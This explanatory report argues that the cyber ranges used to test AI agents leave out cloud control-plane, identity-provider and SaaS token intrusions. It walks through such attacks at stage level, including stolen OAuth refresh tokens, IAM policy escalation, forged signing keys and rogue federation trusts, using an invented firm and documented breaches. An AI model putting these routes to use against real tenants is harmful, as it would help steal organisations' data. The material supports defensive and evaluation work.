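# Cloud, identity and SaaS attack surfaces missing from the cyber ranges used to test AI

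## What are cyber ranges, cloud control planes, identity providers and tokens?

A cyber range is an isolated computer network on which people can practise or measure attacks without harming anyone outside it. Armed forces, universities and security firms use ranges to train staff. AI developers and government institutes now also use them to test AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the results and choose the next step. Testers put an agent inside a range, record how far it gets with an intrusion, and use the result to judge how dangerous the model is. Most published ranges consist of Windows and Linux machines. Many real intrusions instead go through the interface a company uses to manage its rented cloud computers, the service that signs its staff in, or the standing connections between its online applications.

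### Ranges, flags and footholds

According to *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a range may contain real hardware and software, virtual components, or both, and may include a simulated internet with its own web pages, browsers and email. This description doesn't limit ranges to company-run machines. A host-based range is a narrower kind, in which the targets are servers and workstations and an attacker succeeds by gaining control of a machine or its files.

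A capture-the-flag exercise is usually smaller than a range exercise. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, behind a flaw in one program, file or website, and whoever submits the string scores. The solver knows that a flaw exists and roughly where to look. On a range, the attacker faces connected systems, some of which don't help the attack, and has to use what one step yields, such as a password left in a script, in the next. The two formats overlap in practice, since many ranges put flags on their machines to prove that the attacker reached them, and some capture-the-flag events link several machines together.

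A run begins with a goal in plain words, such as copying a payroll file from a finance server. The agent gets tools, normally a command line on an attack machine with the usual scanning programs. Often it also gets a foothold, which is a machine or ordinary user account already inside the network. In a cloud environment, the foothold can be a key instead. Testers limit each run by steps, hours, money or text processed. The AI field counts that text in units called tokens, which are unrelated to the credentials of the same name. These choices greatly affect the result, because an agent that starts with an administrator's password takes a much easier test than one that starts with a web address.

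### A company with 20 servers

Tolland Pumps is an invented manufacturer. It owns 20 servers, which it keeps at its factory. It runs its web shop on Amazon Web Services (AWS), where it rents one cloud organisation, a set of cloud accounts under a single owner. It has one identity provider and subscribes to 30 SaaS (software-as-a-service) applications, including email, expenses, payroll, a customer database and a newsletter tool.

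The 20 servers and the office PCs belong to an Active Directory domain. Active Directory is Microsoft's directory and sign-in system for company-run Windows networks. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a white paper from the German security firm ERNW, describes it as the de facto standard for such networks. When a clerk logs on, a server called a domain controller checks her password and issues a ticket using the Kerberos protocol. Her PC trades that ticket for others, one per service, so she can open the file server and the planning database without entering her password again. An older protocol, NTLM, is also still in use. Groups in the directory determine what she may read. Domain administrators can control every machine in the domain, so an intruder typically moves from machine to machine until they find an administrator's credentials.

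The rented part of Tolland works differently. Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, define cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of configurable resources, which a customer can obtain and release quickly with little involvement from the provider. Many customers share the same pool, and each has a separate area inside it, called a tenant. Mell and Grance distinguish three service models by how much the customer still controls:

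- Infrastructure as a service: the customer rents processing, storage and networks, and runs its own operating systems and programs on them. Tolland's web shop is of this kind.
- Platform as a service: the customer supplies the program, and the provider runs everything underneath it.
- Software as a service: the customer uses a finished application and controls, at most, some of its settings.

An intruder can steal data from a SaaS product without taking over any machines. Tolland's customer database runs on the vendor's servers, but an intruder who wants the customer list needs only an account or a token with enough permission. A test that measures intrusion by counting captured machines would not detect this theft.

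Few companies have moved entirely to the cloud. ERNW cites a survey by the German industry association Bitkom in which 90% of companies used cloud services in 2025, up from 81% a year earlier, while 47% of applications ran wholly in the cloud. So Tolland's mixture of a server room and rented services is fairly ordinary.

### Control planes, roles and policies

A cloud provider's control plane is the interface through which customers create, change and delete resources and permissions. To add a server in the factory, somebody at Tolland has to buy one and plug it in, but adding one in the cloud takes a single request to the control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that the term comes from network routers, where the control plane sets the rules for moving packets and the data plane moves them. When Tolland launches a virtual server, the AWS control plane finds a physical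 machine with spare capacity, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds firewall rules. The running server is part of the data plane, as is reading and writing files in cloud storage.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has the same division. According to Microsoft, an engineer's operation ends as a call to the control plane's programming interface whether it starts in the web portal, at a command line or in an automated build script. Protection on one plane may not extend to the other. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives the example of a lock that stops users from deleting a database but not from emptying it with ordinary queries.

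Identity and access management (IAM) rules determine which identity may do what to which resource on the control plane. On AWS, a policy is a document that lists permissions, and an administrator attaches it to an identity or a resource. AWS evaluates the policies each time an identity makes a request. The request fails unless a policy permits it, according to AWS's *Example IAM identity-based policies*.

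Identities on AWS include users and roles. A user belongs to one person or program and can hold a password or a long-lived key. A role, as AWS's *IAM roles* defines it, has permissions but no password or long-lived key of its own. When someone with the right to assume a role does so, AWS gives them temporary credentials for that session. According to AWS's *Common scenarios for IAM roles*, a user who switches to a role in the web console loses their original permissions until they leave the role. Roles can also give access from one account to another. AWS recommends that customers spread their applications and data over several accounts and use roles to move between them, so Tolland keeps its web shop in one account and its backups in another, and one role lets the shop's administrators reach the backups.

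Software can assume roles too. Tolland's web shop runs on a virtual server whose role lets it read product photographs and store orders, so the programmers don't have to leave a permanent key on the disk. But every application on that server can get the role's temporary credentials, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. Anyone who takes over the server can therefore expect to use the role's permissions in the cloud, at least until the credentials expire. This is one way an intrusion can cross from a machine into the control plane. Security people call an intrusion that crosses in either direction a hybrid intrusion.

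IAM itself has a control plane. The examples in AWS's *Appendix A* include creating a role, attaching a policy to a role and changing a password. Permission to edit permissions is therefore especially valuable. An engineer who is allowed to attach any policy to any role can, in effect, do anything in the account, and each step looks like routine administration.

### Identity providers and single sign-on

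With 30 applications and no central sign-in, each Tolland employee would need up to 30 passwords, and the company would have to close up to 30 accounts whenever somebody left. An identity provider, such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta, checks who employees are for all the applications. Employees sign in there once and can then open the applications without further passwords. This is called single sign-on, and it relies on an agreement called federation. An administrator registers the identity provider with each application, which then accepts signed statements from the provider ("this is the clerk from accounts") in place of a password. SAML and OpenID Connect are the two common formats for these statements.

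Cloud accounts can also join a federation. Tolland's engineers reach their AWS roles through the identity provider. The IAM control plane includes an action that updates the registered SAML provider, so someone with permission to use it can change whose statements the cloud account accepts.

An identity provider is also more exposed than a domain controller. ERNW notes that anyone in the world can reach Entra ID's sign-in service, while outsiders can typically reach an Active Directory on a protected local network only through a VPN, an encrypted connection into the company network. An attacker who compromises one identity may also get immediate access to many connected services.

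### One sign-in, step by step

Suppose the clerk opens Tolland's expenses application in her browser. Details vary between products, but a typical sign-in with OpenID Connect, which builds on the OAuth 2.0 standard, goes as follows.

1. The application has no password on file for her. It redirects her browser to the identity provider's sign-in page.
2. She types her password and then supplies a second factor, for example a code from her phone or a touch on a hardware key.
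3. The identity provider checks the company's access rules. Microsoft places this check between sign-in and the issue of any token. A rule might admit only company-managed laptops, say.
4. The identity provider stores a cookie in her browser. The cookie marks a session, and because of it the next application she opens will not ask for her password. The browser then returns to the expenses application with a short-lived authorization code.
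5. The application's server sends the code straight to the identity provider, along with a secret that proves which application it is. In exchange it receives an access token and, in many set-ups, a refresh token. An ID token, which names the person who has signed in, comes with them.
6. The application starts its own session with the clerk. When it needs the name of the manager who approves her claims, it presents the access token to the company directory, which checks the token and answers.

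*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes an access token as a string that denotes a specific scope and lifetime, among other attributes. The scope limits what the token's holder may do. A refresh token is used only to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, and it is sent only to the server that issued it, never to the service that holds the data.

The clerk uses the second factor only once in this sequence, in step 2. After that, the tokens serve as proof of her login. Most access tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines these as tokens that anyone who has them can use, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Someone who copies the clerk's token can usually use it from another computer without knowing her password or holding her phone. Some providers can bind tokens to a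 device or key, which makes a copied token much less useful on its own. AWS temporary credentials include a comparable session token, which AWS requires with every call made with those credentials. AWS rejects the credentials after a set interval.

*OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft standard still in progress, notes that the OAuth 2.0 specification has no binding rule on whether refresh tokens expire, so it does not limit how long a copied token works. By default, Microsoft's refresh tokens last 24 hours in single-page web applications and 90 days everywhere else. Each use produces a replacement, but Microsoft does not revoke the old token, so both can work at the same time. The replacement for a 90-day token probably lasts a fresh 90 days, since Microsoft describes replacements inheriting the original's expiry time only for single-page applications.

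### One OAuth grant between two applications

OAuth also connects applications to each other. Tolland's sales manager wants the newsletter tool to pick up new contacts from the customer database every night. Before OAuth, she would have given the tool her database password. Hardt lists several problems with this. The tool had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed. She could cut it off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other tool that used it. A break-in at any of these tools exposed the password and all the data it protected.

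With OAuth, the sales manager clicks "connect" in the newsletter tool, which sends her browser to the customer database's authorization server. She signs in there through Tolland's identity provider. A consent page then names the newsletter tool and the permissions it wants, in this case to read contacts. If she agrees, the server issues a code, which the newsletter tool exchanges for an access token and a refresh token. Her permission is an OAuth grant, and the ongoing connection it allows is a SaaS integration. What the integration can access depends on the scopes in the request. Google gives the example of a token for its calendar service, which does not give access to a user's contacts.

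From then on, the newsletter tool's server uses the refresh token each night to get a new access token and copy the contacts. The sales manager doesn't need to be signed in. The newsletter company stores the refresh token on its own servers, outside Tolland's network, and the nightly traffic passes between two vendors, so it never reaches Tolland's firewall or domain controllers.

Suppose that the sales manager falls for a phishing email and then changes her password. The newsletter tool never had the old password, so it has nothing to update. OAuth was designed to keep passwords away from such tools, so changing the password ends the tool's grant only if the service that issued it revokes grants when a password changes. Microsoft documents what happens to tokens from its own platform. The last column of the table covers what Microsoft calls confidential clients, which are applications that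 can keep a secret on a server, as the newsletter tool does.

| Event | Browser session begun with a password | Token obtained with a password | Token held by an application's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password expires | survives | survives | survives |
| User changes the password | ends | ends | survives |
| Administrator resets it in the Azure portal | ends | ends | survives |
| Administrator resets it in the Entra admin center | ends | ends | ends |
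| Administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens | ends | ends | ends |

Two administrators who both believe that they have reset a password may thus leave different things alive, depending on which web page they used.

Other providers have different rules for what a password change revokes. Under the policy in Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, it revokes the tokens of applications that read a user's mail, except those built on Apps Script, Google's own scripting service. Access limited to the calendar survives, according to *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a help page from Nylas, a company that sells such integrations. At Auth0, a sign-in service for software developers, a password reset ends the user's sessions but leaves refresh tokens valid. Auth0's *Revoke Refresh Tokens when a User Changes or Reset Password*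 explains how customers can revoke those tokens themselves.

In Tolland's case, the identity provider manages the sales manager's password, but the database vendor issued the grant. Changing the password therefore affects the grant only if the provider has a way to notify the vendor and the vendor acts on the notice. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation lets services subscribe to notices of events such as a password change or a disabled account, according to *Azure B2C revoke refresh tokens* (2020), an answer on Microsoft's support site. But adoption seems limited even within Microsoft. ERNW obtained and analysed access tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services and found support in 33. Among the services that officially support it, SharePoint and Teams enforced a revocation within about 10 to 30 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, typically took around five minutes.

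Some integrations don't act on behalf of any employee. They use what security people call non-human identities, which are the accounts, keys and roles assigned to software. The AWS role on Tolland's web server is one. Google's version, the service account, belongs to an application. It has a generated email address and at least one pair of cryptographic keys, and the application signs a request with the private key to obtain an access token. This requires neither a user's consent nor a second factor. Even if Tolland made every employee choose a new password, a copied service-account key would keep working until somebody found and revoked it.

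## How does an intrusion through cloud, identity and SaaS differ from one through a company network?

Tolland keeps customer records in both the planning database on a factory server, which holds past orders, and the SaaS customer database, which holds contacts, quotes and support cases. An intruder has to get into the company's network and take over machines there to reach the planning database, but needs only an account or a token to reach the customer database.

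Both routes go through the same stages: entry, discovery, gaining privilege, movement, persistence and data theft. Tolland and the two intrusions there are invented, though many of the intrusions' steps also occur in the real cases that follow.

### Two intrusions at Tolland, stage by stage

The network intruder starts by emailing the clerk in accounts an attachment that looks like an invoice. When she opens it, a program starts on her office PC with her permissions and begins taking instructions from outside. This requires a believable message and a program that Tolland's security software doesn't recognise. The token intruder breaks into a vendor whose product Tolland has connected to the customer database, and copies the refresh tokens stored on the vendor's servers, without contacting anyone at Tolland. That break-in may well be an ordinary network intrusion, but it goes through the vendor's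 machines rather than Tolland's.

How much the token intruder gains depends on the product. Tolland's newsletter tool is only allowed to read contacts, so its token would give the intruder a contact list but no further access. But suppose Tolland has also connected a chat tool for its website, and the employee who approved the connection let it read support cases as well as contacts.

The next step is discovery. The network intruder queries Active Directory for lists of users, groups and computers, which an ordinary account can usually read, and scans the network to see which machines respond. This intruder needs to know how Windows networks are normally laid out and has to guess which of the 20 servers holds the orders. The token intruder queries the customer database for the types of record it contains and the number of each. That requires knowing one vendor's record types and query language.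 Vendors publish most of this information for their customers' programmers. In one of the support cases, an engineer who wanted help with the web shop has pasted in an AWS access key. The intruder then has to start discovery again in AWS, to find out whose key it is and what it gives access to.

To gain privilege, the network intruder looks for stronger credentials on machines they already control. An administrator recently logged on to the clerk's PC to repair it, and their credentials are still in its memory. The intruder uses these to get into a server and finds a domain administrator's credentials there. The token intruder has to read policies instead. The AWS key belongs to an old build script, which has permission to attach any policy to any identity. With a single request, the intruder makes the script's identity an administrator, without exploiting any software flaw. The hard part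 is noticing that permission, which may be one of hundreds spread over many documents.

The factory intruder moves from the PC to the file server and then to the planning database, entering each machine over the network with a remote-management protocol. A firewall between the office and the servers could block this movement. In a cloud or SaaS intrusion, movement means gaining the use of another identity, or crossing into another account, tenant or application. The token intruder used the key to get from the customer database to AWS, and now assumes the role that lets the shop's administrators reach the backup account, all without entering any machine. A firewall like the factory's would not stop this, because these services answer requests from the public internet unless the customer has restricted the addresses. Rules that limit which roles an identity may assume, from which addresses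 and with what proof, can block the intruder.

Both intruders want to keep their access even if Tolland notices them. The network intruder installs a program that starts whenever the server does, and adds a spare administrator account. Tolland can remove both by rebuilding the machines and cleaning up the directory. The token intruder creates a second key for the build script and a new role that an outside AWS account can assume. Rebuilding every machine in the factory would remove neither the key nor the role. Tolland would have to check its keys, roles, grants and federation settings one service at a time, and the chat tool's refresh token may keep working until someone revokes it.

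In the last stage, the network intruder gathers the order files on one server, compresses them and sends them out over Tolland's internet line, where someone may notice an unusually large transfer. The token intruder copies data from the database vendor's and AWS's data centres to a rented server, so none of the traffic passes through Tolland's network.

The two intrusions therefore leave traces in different places. In the table, CloudTrail is the AWS service that records requests to the control plane.

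| Stage | Traces of the network intruder | Traces of the token intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Mail filter; security software on the clerk's PC | The chat-tool company's own logs; the customer database's record of a connection by the chat tool |
| Discovery | Domain controller, if it logs directory queries; network monitoring | The customer database's query log; CloudTrail |
| Gaining privilege | Security software on the PC and the server; log-on records | CloudTrail: a policy attached to an identity |
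| Movement | Log-on records of each machine entered; internal firewall | CloudTrail: a role assumed in another account |
| Persistence | Domain controller: a new account; security software: a new program | CloudTrail: a new key and a new role |
| Data theft | File-access records, if switched on; firewall traffic | The customer database's export log; storage-access records, if switched on |

Most of the network intruder's traces are on Tolland's own machines, and someone who controls a machine can often delete its records. Cloud and SaaS providers keep logs on their own systems, which makes the logs harder to tamper with. But the provider decides what to record, and keeps some records only if the customer asks for them. Microsoft's *Storm-0501’s evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025), a report on an extortion group, advises Azure customers to enable logging for their file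 storage so that they can reconstruct an intruder's actions.

An intrusion that uses a valid token or key is also hard to recognise in the logs. An unknown program on a server is suspicious in itself, but this intruder's requests are ones that the token or key is allowed to make. Only the details look wrong, such as an unfamiliar address, an odd hour or the amount of data.

### Stolen passwords: the Snowflake thefts

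Snowflake runs a cloud service that companies use to store and analyse large amounts of data. In 2024 a financially motivated group signed in to the tenants of many Snowflake customers, copied their data and offered it for sale. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, calls the group UNC5537.

The group signed in with ordinary usernames and passwords. According to a joint statement by Snowflake, Mandiant and the security firm CrowdStrike, it had bought them or obtained them through infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and similar data from an infected computer. Some of the credentials were stolen as early as 2020, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported from Mandiant's findings, and at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had had credentials exposed before. Infected computers therefore played a part, but someone else may have infected them years before the group used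 the passwords in 2024.

Each affected tenant accepted a correct password from any address on the internet. According to Mandiant's findings, quoted by TechTarget, the tenants didn't require a second factor, many of the passwords had not changed for as long as four years, and no allow list limited sign-ins to trusted locations. A second factor would probably have stopped the thefts, since the joint statement describes a campaign aimed at users who signed in without one. Changing passwords regularly would have made the oldest stolen ones useless, and an allow list would have blocked an intruder who used a correct password from an untrusted address.

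Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 potentially exposed organisations. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* describes more than 160 customers as compromised, including Santander and Ticketmaster. Some organisations may have been notified without having data stolen, so the number of thefts may be lower.

Snowflake stresses that the investigations found no vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its own platform. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but Mandiant and CrowdStrike also reached it. Snowflake's defaults still mattered, because it did not announce a policy that let customers' administrators require a second factor of every user until July 2024, after the thefts. From October 2024 it required a second factor by default for human users in new accounts, but exempted service users, the non-human identities through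 which other software connects. In December 2024 it announced that it would block sign-ins with a password alone by November 2025.

The group also got into a former Snowflake employee's demo accounts, which held no sensitive data. Snowflake says these accounts, unlike its corporate and production systems, were not protected by Okta or multi-factor authentication.

The thieves needed little technical skill once they had bought the passwords, and the damage came from repeating a simple intrusion many times. An AI agent with a working password and some knowledge of database queries would have a much shorter task than the network intruder at Tolland.

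### Tokens stolen from suppliers: Salesloft Drift and Vercel

A second factor wouldn't have helped the victims of the largest 2025 theft among these cases. The theft involved Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other applications, mainly Salesforce, which hosts companies' customer databases. Each connection used an OAuth grant, and Salesloft held the tokens.

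Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client notice from the law firm McDermott. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an actor Google tracks as UNC6395 used the tokens to steal data from Salesforce customers between 8 and 18 August.

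The intruders worked much as the token intruder did at Tolland. They counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a tenant, then exported large volumes of records. They then searched the exported data for passwords, AWS access keys and Snowflake tokens. Larsen and colleagues believe the main purpose was to collect credentials. An intruder can use credentials found in a support case to move from a customer database into a cloud account that has no technical connection with it.

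Each customer's Salesforce tenant trusted Drift because the customer had agreed to the connection, so Salesforce accepted the tokens. The researchers found no flaw in the core Salesforce platform. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. This figure, like the one for Snowflake, counts possible victims. The researchers describe the same few kinds of query, so the work was probably similar across tenants, and the intruders could have automated most of it.

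Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. At first Salesloft believed that the campaign had not affected customers who didn't use the Salesforce connection. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruders had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. (Workspace is Google's package of email, documents and file storage for companies.) The researchers then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

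Controls at different companies could have stopped or limited the theft. If Salesloft had noticed the break-in by June and replaced the tokens, the stolen copies would have been useless in August. Customers could have let Drift read less data and kept passwords and keys out of support cases. Restricting the IP addresses from which Salesforce would accept Drift's tokens looks like the most direct remedy. Most of the attackers' addresses that Larsen and colleagues published belong to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and a few belong to hosting companies. A rule that admitted only Salesloft's servers would have refused requests from these addresses even though the tokens were valid.

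The intruders deleted the query jobs they had run, but this didn't affect the logs. Larsen and colleagues told customers to look in Salesforce's event logs for unusual activity by the Drift connection and ask Salesforce for the exact queries. A customer that examined only its own machines would have had no reason to suspect anything.

In the Drift thefts, the stolen token mostly gave access to the data the integration was meant to read. The intrusion at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies, went further. Vercel (2026) traces it to Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into their Vercel account, and from there entered one of Vercel's internal environments. The attacker then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings a program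 reads as it runs, often including passwords and keys for other services.

Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes the early stages of the intrusion. The company stopped an intruder in its AWS environment in March 2026, but learned only in April that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's office product with a Vercel account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so it may not have assessed the supplier before the employee's consent connected it to Vercel's Workspace. The security firm Trend Micro traces the break-in at Context.ai to an infostealer infection in about February 2026, which Context.ai's statement does not mention.

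Vercel doesn't explain how the attacker turned a token into control of the whole Workspace account. A stolen mail token can lead to further sign-ins, as happened the following month at Composio (2026), whose service connects AI agents to other applications. The attacker took employees' Gmail tokens and used them to get into other systems through magic links, which are emailed links that sign in whoever opens them. Anyone who can read a mailbox can use its magic links, and often its password-reset messages. Permission to read mail can therefore also give access to other accounts, which a consent page wouldn't mention.

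Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, written by a seller of email security, treats the intrusions at Vercel and Composio as the same attack, in which the attacker got in with a stolen OAuth token. But Composio reported in its own bulletin that the attacker got in through an internal AI tool that monitored its systems, and it suspects that the attacker had help from AI. The later stages of the two intrusions look alike. Composio counted 5,001 leaked connections to the code-hosting service GitHub, compared with 12 to Gmail and a handful to other applications.

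Composio's clean-up also showed that this kind of access is hard to end. Composio warned customers that deleting a connection on its platform doesn't guarantee that the other service will stop accepting the token. It could not revoke the token at all for some connections, which it put at under 5%. Google, for example, refuses a request to revoke a token when a Workspace administrator has approved the application, so the administrator has to remove it.

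Vercel has not said how many customers were affected. It first reported a limited subset, then found a small number of additional accounts after searching its logs for reads of environment variables. In the same search, it also found a few compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to the incident.

Google Workspace settings that stopped employees from granting such broad permissions on their own would have prevented the first step into Vercel. Context.ai says that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the grant, but Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, and Vercel's bulletin doesn't discuss the point. Vercel's customers could already mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value back. The attacker decrypted variables without this mark. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults.

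Vercel judged the attacker highly sophisticated because they moved quickly and understood Vercel's API in detail. This expertise differs from that of a network intruder, who may know the weaknesses of Kerberos but not which of Vercel's variables decrypt to readable text.

### Forged tokens: Storm-0558

In the Drift and Vercel cases, someone at the victim had approved the access that the intruder abused. The China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had no such approval from any customer when it read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, in the summer of 2023.

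The group forged its tokens using a signing key that Microsoft had generated, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. An identity provider signs each token with a private key, and the mail service checks the signature. A valid signature proves that whoever made the token had the key, but not that a user signed in. The group therefore exploited the mail service's trust in Microsoft's own signing key, on which every customer of the service depended.

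Industrial Cyber reports that the intrusion affected 22 organisations and over 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*.

The customers could have done very little to prevent this. A stronger password or a second factor protects the step at which the identity provider issues a token, and Storm-0558 skipped that step, so a forged token may leave no sign-in record. A customer would have to find the intrusion in the mail service's record of who opened which messages, if the customer had one.

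The US government's review of the case, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), found that the intrusion was preventable and named "the cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" as one reason. Schneier (2024) quotes this passage in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*. In a system of signed tokens, the provider has to keep its keys where nobody can copy them, retire old ones, and make each service refuse tokens signed with a key that isn't meant for that service. A stolen key would then either have expired or give access to much less.

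### From Active Directory to the cloud: Storm-0501

The four thefts so far ended inside online services and involved the victims' own servers little or not at all. The group that Microsoft calls Storm-0501 moved from a victim's own servers into its online services. The victim was a large enterprise with several subsidiaries. Each subsidiary had its own Active Directory domain, and some had separate Azure tenants. Microsoft's account begins after the group had gained domain administrator privileges in one domain.

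The early part resembles the network intrusion at Tolland. The group checked machines for Microsoft's security software before acting on them, and appears to have avoided those running it. Only one of the compromised domains had the software on a significant scale. The group moved between machines with a remote-management tool. It also imitated a domain controller, which let it request the password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords) of any user in the domain.

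Storm-0501 reached the cloud through a synchronisation server. Many companies run one so that employees can use the same account in Active Directory and Entra ID, and the server has its own account in Entra ID. Storm-0501 took over such a server and used its account to map the users, roles and resources of the first tenant. It then tried to sign in as several privileged users. Microsoft believes the attackers had valid credentials, but multifactor authentication and the company's access rules blocked the sign-ins.

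The group went back to the company network, crossed into another domain, took over a second synchronisation server and mapped the tenant that server belonged to. There it found a non-human identity with no second factor registered that held the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra ID. The account also existed in Active Directory, so the intruders reset its password there, and the synchronisation server copied the new password to the cloud as usual. When they signed in, Entra ID prompted them to register a second factor, and they registered their own.

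The intruders still could not sign in to the Azure portal, because the company's rules admitted administrators only from a device registered in both Active Directory and Entra ID. They had to move through the company network again, trying one machine after another until they found a server that met the condition. A test environment with only the Windows network, or only the cloud tenant, could not reproduce this problem.

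To keep its access, the group used the Global Administrator role to register its own Entra ID tenant as a trusted identity provider for the victim's tenant. It could then issue signed statements in the name of almost any user, much as Storm-0558 could, but for only one customer. It also gave itself the Owner role over all the company's Azure subscriptions. Both changes were valid uses of an administrator's permissions.

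The group opened the company's storage accounts to the internet, copied the data to its own infrastructure and began deleting the originals and the backups. Locks and immutability policies, which prevent anyone from changing or deleting stored data, blocked some of the deletions. The group removed many of these protections and continued deleting. It used a new key to encrypt the data it still couldn't delete, then deleted the key. Azure keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, so a victim can normally recover data encrypted this way. The group sent its ransom demand through Microsoft Teams from a compromised employee account.

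Microsoft does not name the company or say how much data it lost. It recommends two controls that would have blocked the intruder's route. The first is that accounts with the Global Administrator role should exist only in the cloud, where a password reset in Active Directory can't affect them. The second is that every privileged account should already have a second factor, so that an intruder can't be the first to register one. Microsoft has also restricted what synchronisation accounts can do in Entra ID.

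## How many real intrusions take these routes?

The Drift, Vercel and Storm-0501 intrusions are well documented because they were large or unusual, so they can't show how common such intrusions are. The best evidence on that comes from annual reports in which security companies count the cases they have investigated. Palo Alto Networks claims in a press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), that intruders exploited identity weaknesses in 89% of investigations. The cases behind that figure don't show that 89% of intrusions avoided the Windows and Linux machines that fill most published ranges, which would make those ranges a poor guide to real attacks.

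### One caseload, four answers

The press release summarises Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which covers more than 750 cases that the company's incident-response team, Unit 42, handled between October 2024 and September 2025. The clients had from fewer than 50 to more than 100,000 staff, and about 65% were headquartered in the US.

For each case, Unit 42 recorded which parts of the victim's systems the intrusion touched. Identity was involved in 89% of cases, endpoints (mainly PCs and servers) in 61%, the network in 50% and the cloud in 20%. These figures overlap because 87% of the intrusions touched at least two parts.

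"Identity" is a very broad category here. If an intruder guesses the password of Tolland's clerk, signs in to the factory's VPN and then moves through the Windows servers, that is an identity case, but a host-based range with an Active Directory domain can reproduce nearly all of it. In one passage, the report counts cases in which an identity-related element was "a critical source of the investigation", which could mean only that investigators found sign-in records useful. In another, it calls identity weaknesses a determining factor in just over half of the intrusions.

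The report's claim that identity-based techniques account for 65% of initial access has the same problem. Expert Insights' *90% of Breaches Linked to Preventable Gaps, Unit 42 Finds* breaks this down into social engineering (33%), credential misuse and password guessing (21%), and misconfigured permissions and insiders (11%). The 21% includes sign-ins to VPNs as well as to cloud services.

About 35% of Unit 42's cases involved cloud or SaaS assets. This figure comes closer to measuring what a host-based range leaves out, but it includes any case in which investigators collected logs or disk images from a cloud environment, or reviewed activity in an externally hosted application, even if the intruder did most of the damage elsewhere. Data from SaaS applications was relevant in 23% of cases, up from 6% in 2022. Some of that growth may reflect companies moving more of their data into these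 applications.

The lowest figure comes from charts in which Palo Alto Networks gives each case a single type. Compromise of a cloud control plane made up less than 1% of cases in both North America and the Europe, Middle East and Africa region, while network intrusion made up 34% and 47% respectively. But a hybrid intrusion like Storm-0501's could easily be counted as network intrusion or ransomware, which would hide its cloud part. Another 16% of the North American cases were business email compromise, a kind of fraud in which the attacker often takes over a company mailbox. If Microsoft or Google hosts the mailbox, the attacker may never touch a company-run machine.

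### Exploited software is still the most common way in

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the firm's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. It gives the sample size as more than 500,000 hours of work. The percentages in its appendix would fit a sample of 412 cases, with the smallest, 0.2%, representing one case.

Where Mandiant could identify the entry route, 32% of intrusions began with an exploited software vulnerability, the most common route for the sixth year running. Voice phishing followed with 11%, then access inherited from another intruder (10%) and stolen credentials (9%). Third-party compromise, which includes thefts like Drift, accounted for 5%. The most frequently exploited vulnerabilities were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint Server, all of which companies can run on their own servers.

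Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) shows a similar pattern in a much larger sample. It combines Verizon's own data with data from incident responders, law enforcement and industry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploitation overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history. Across more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, exploitation accounted for 31% of cases, up from 20%, and credential abuse for 13%, according to Security Point Break (2026). In Unit 42's cases, exploitation tied with phishing at 22% each.

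Intruders also often work on machines after they get in. Mandiant's investigators list what they saw at any stage of an intrusion in an appendix, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Intruders used Windows remote desktop in 22.1% of cases and Windows file sharing or its administrative shares in 19.4%. They used cloud accounts in 9.5%, application tokens in 5.3% and cloud application integrations in 4.6%.

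Ransomware also remains common, appearing in 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Akira, the variant Mandiant saw most often, encrypts files on local drives and network shares. Encryption occurred in 78% of Unit 42's extortion cases, down from 92% a year earlier. A host-based range can include most of what these attackers do.

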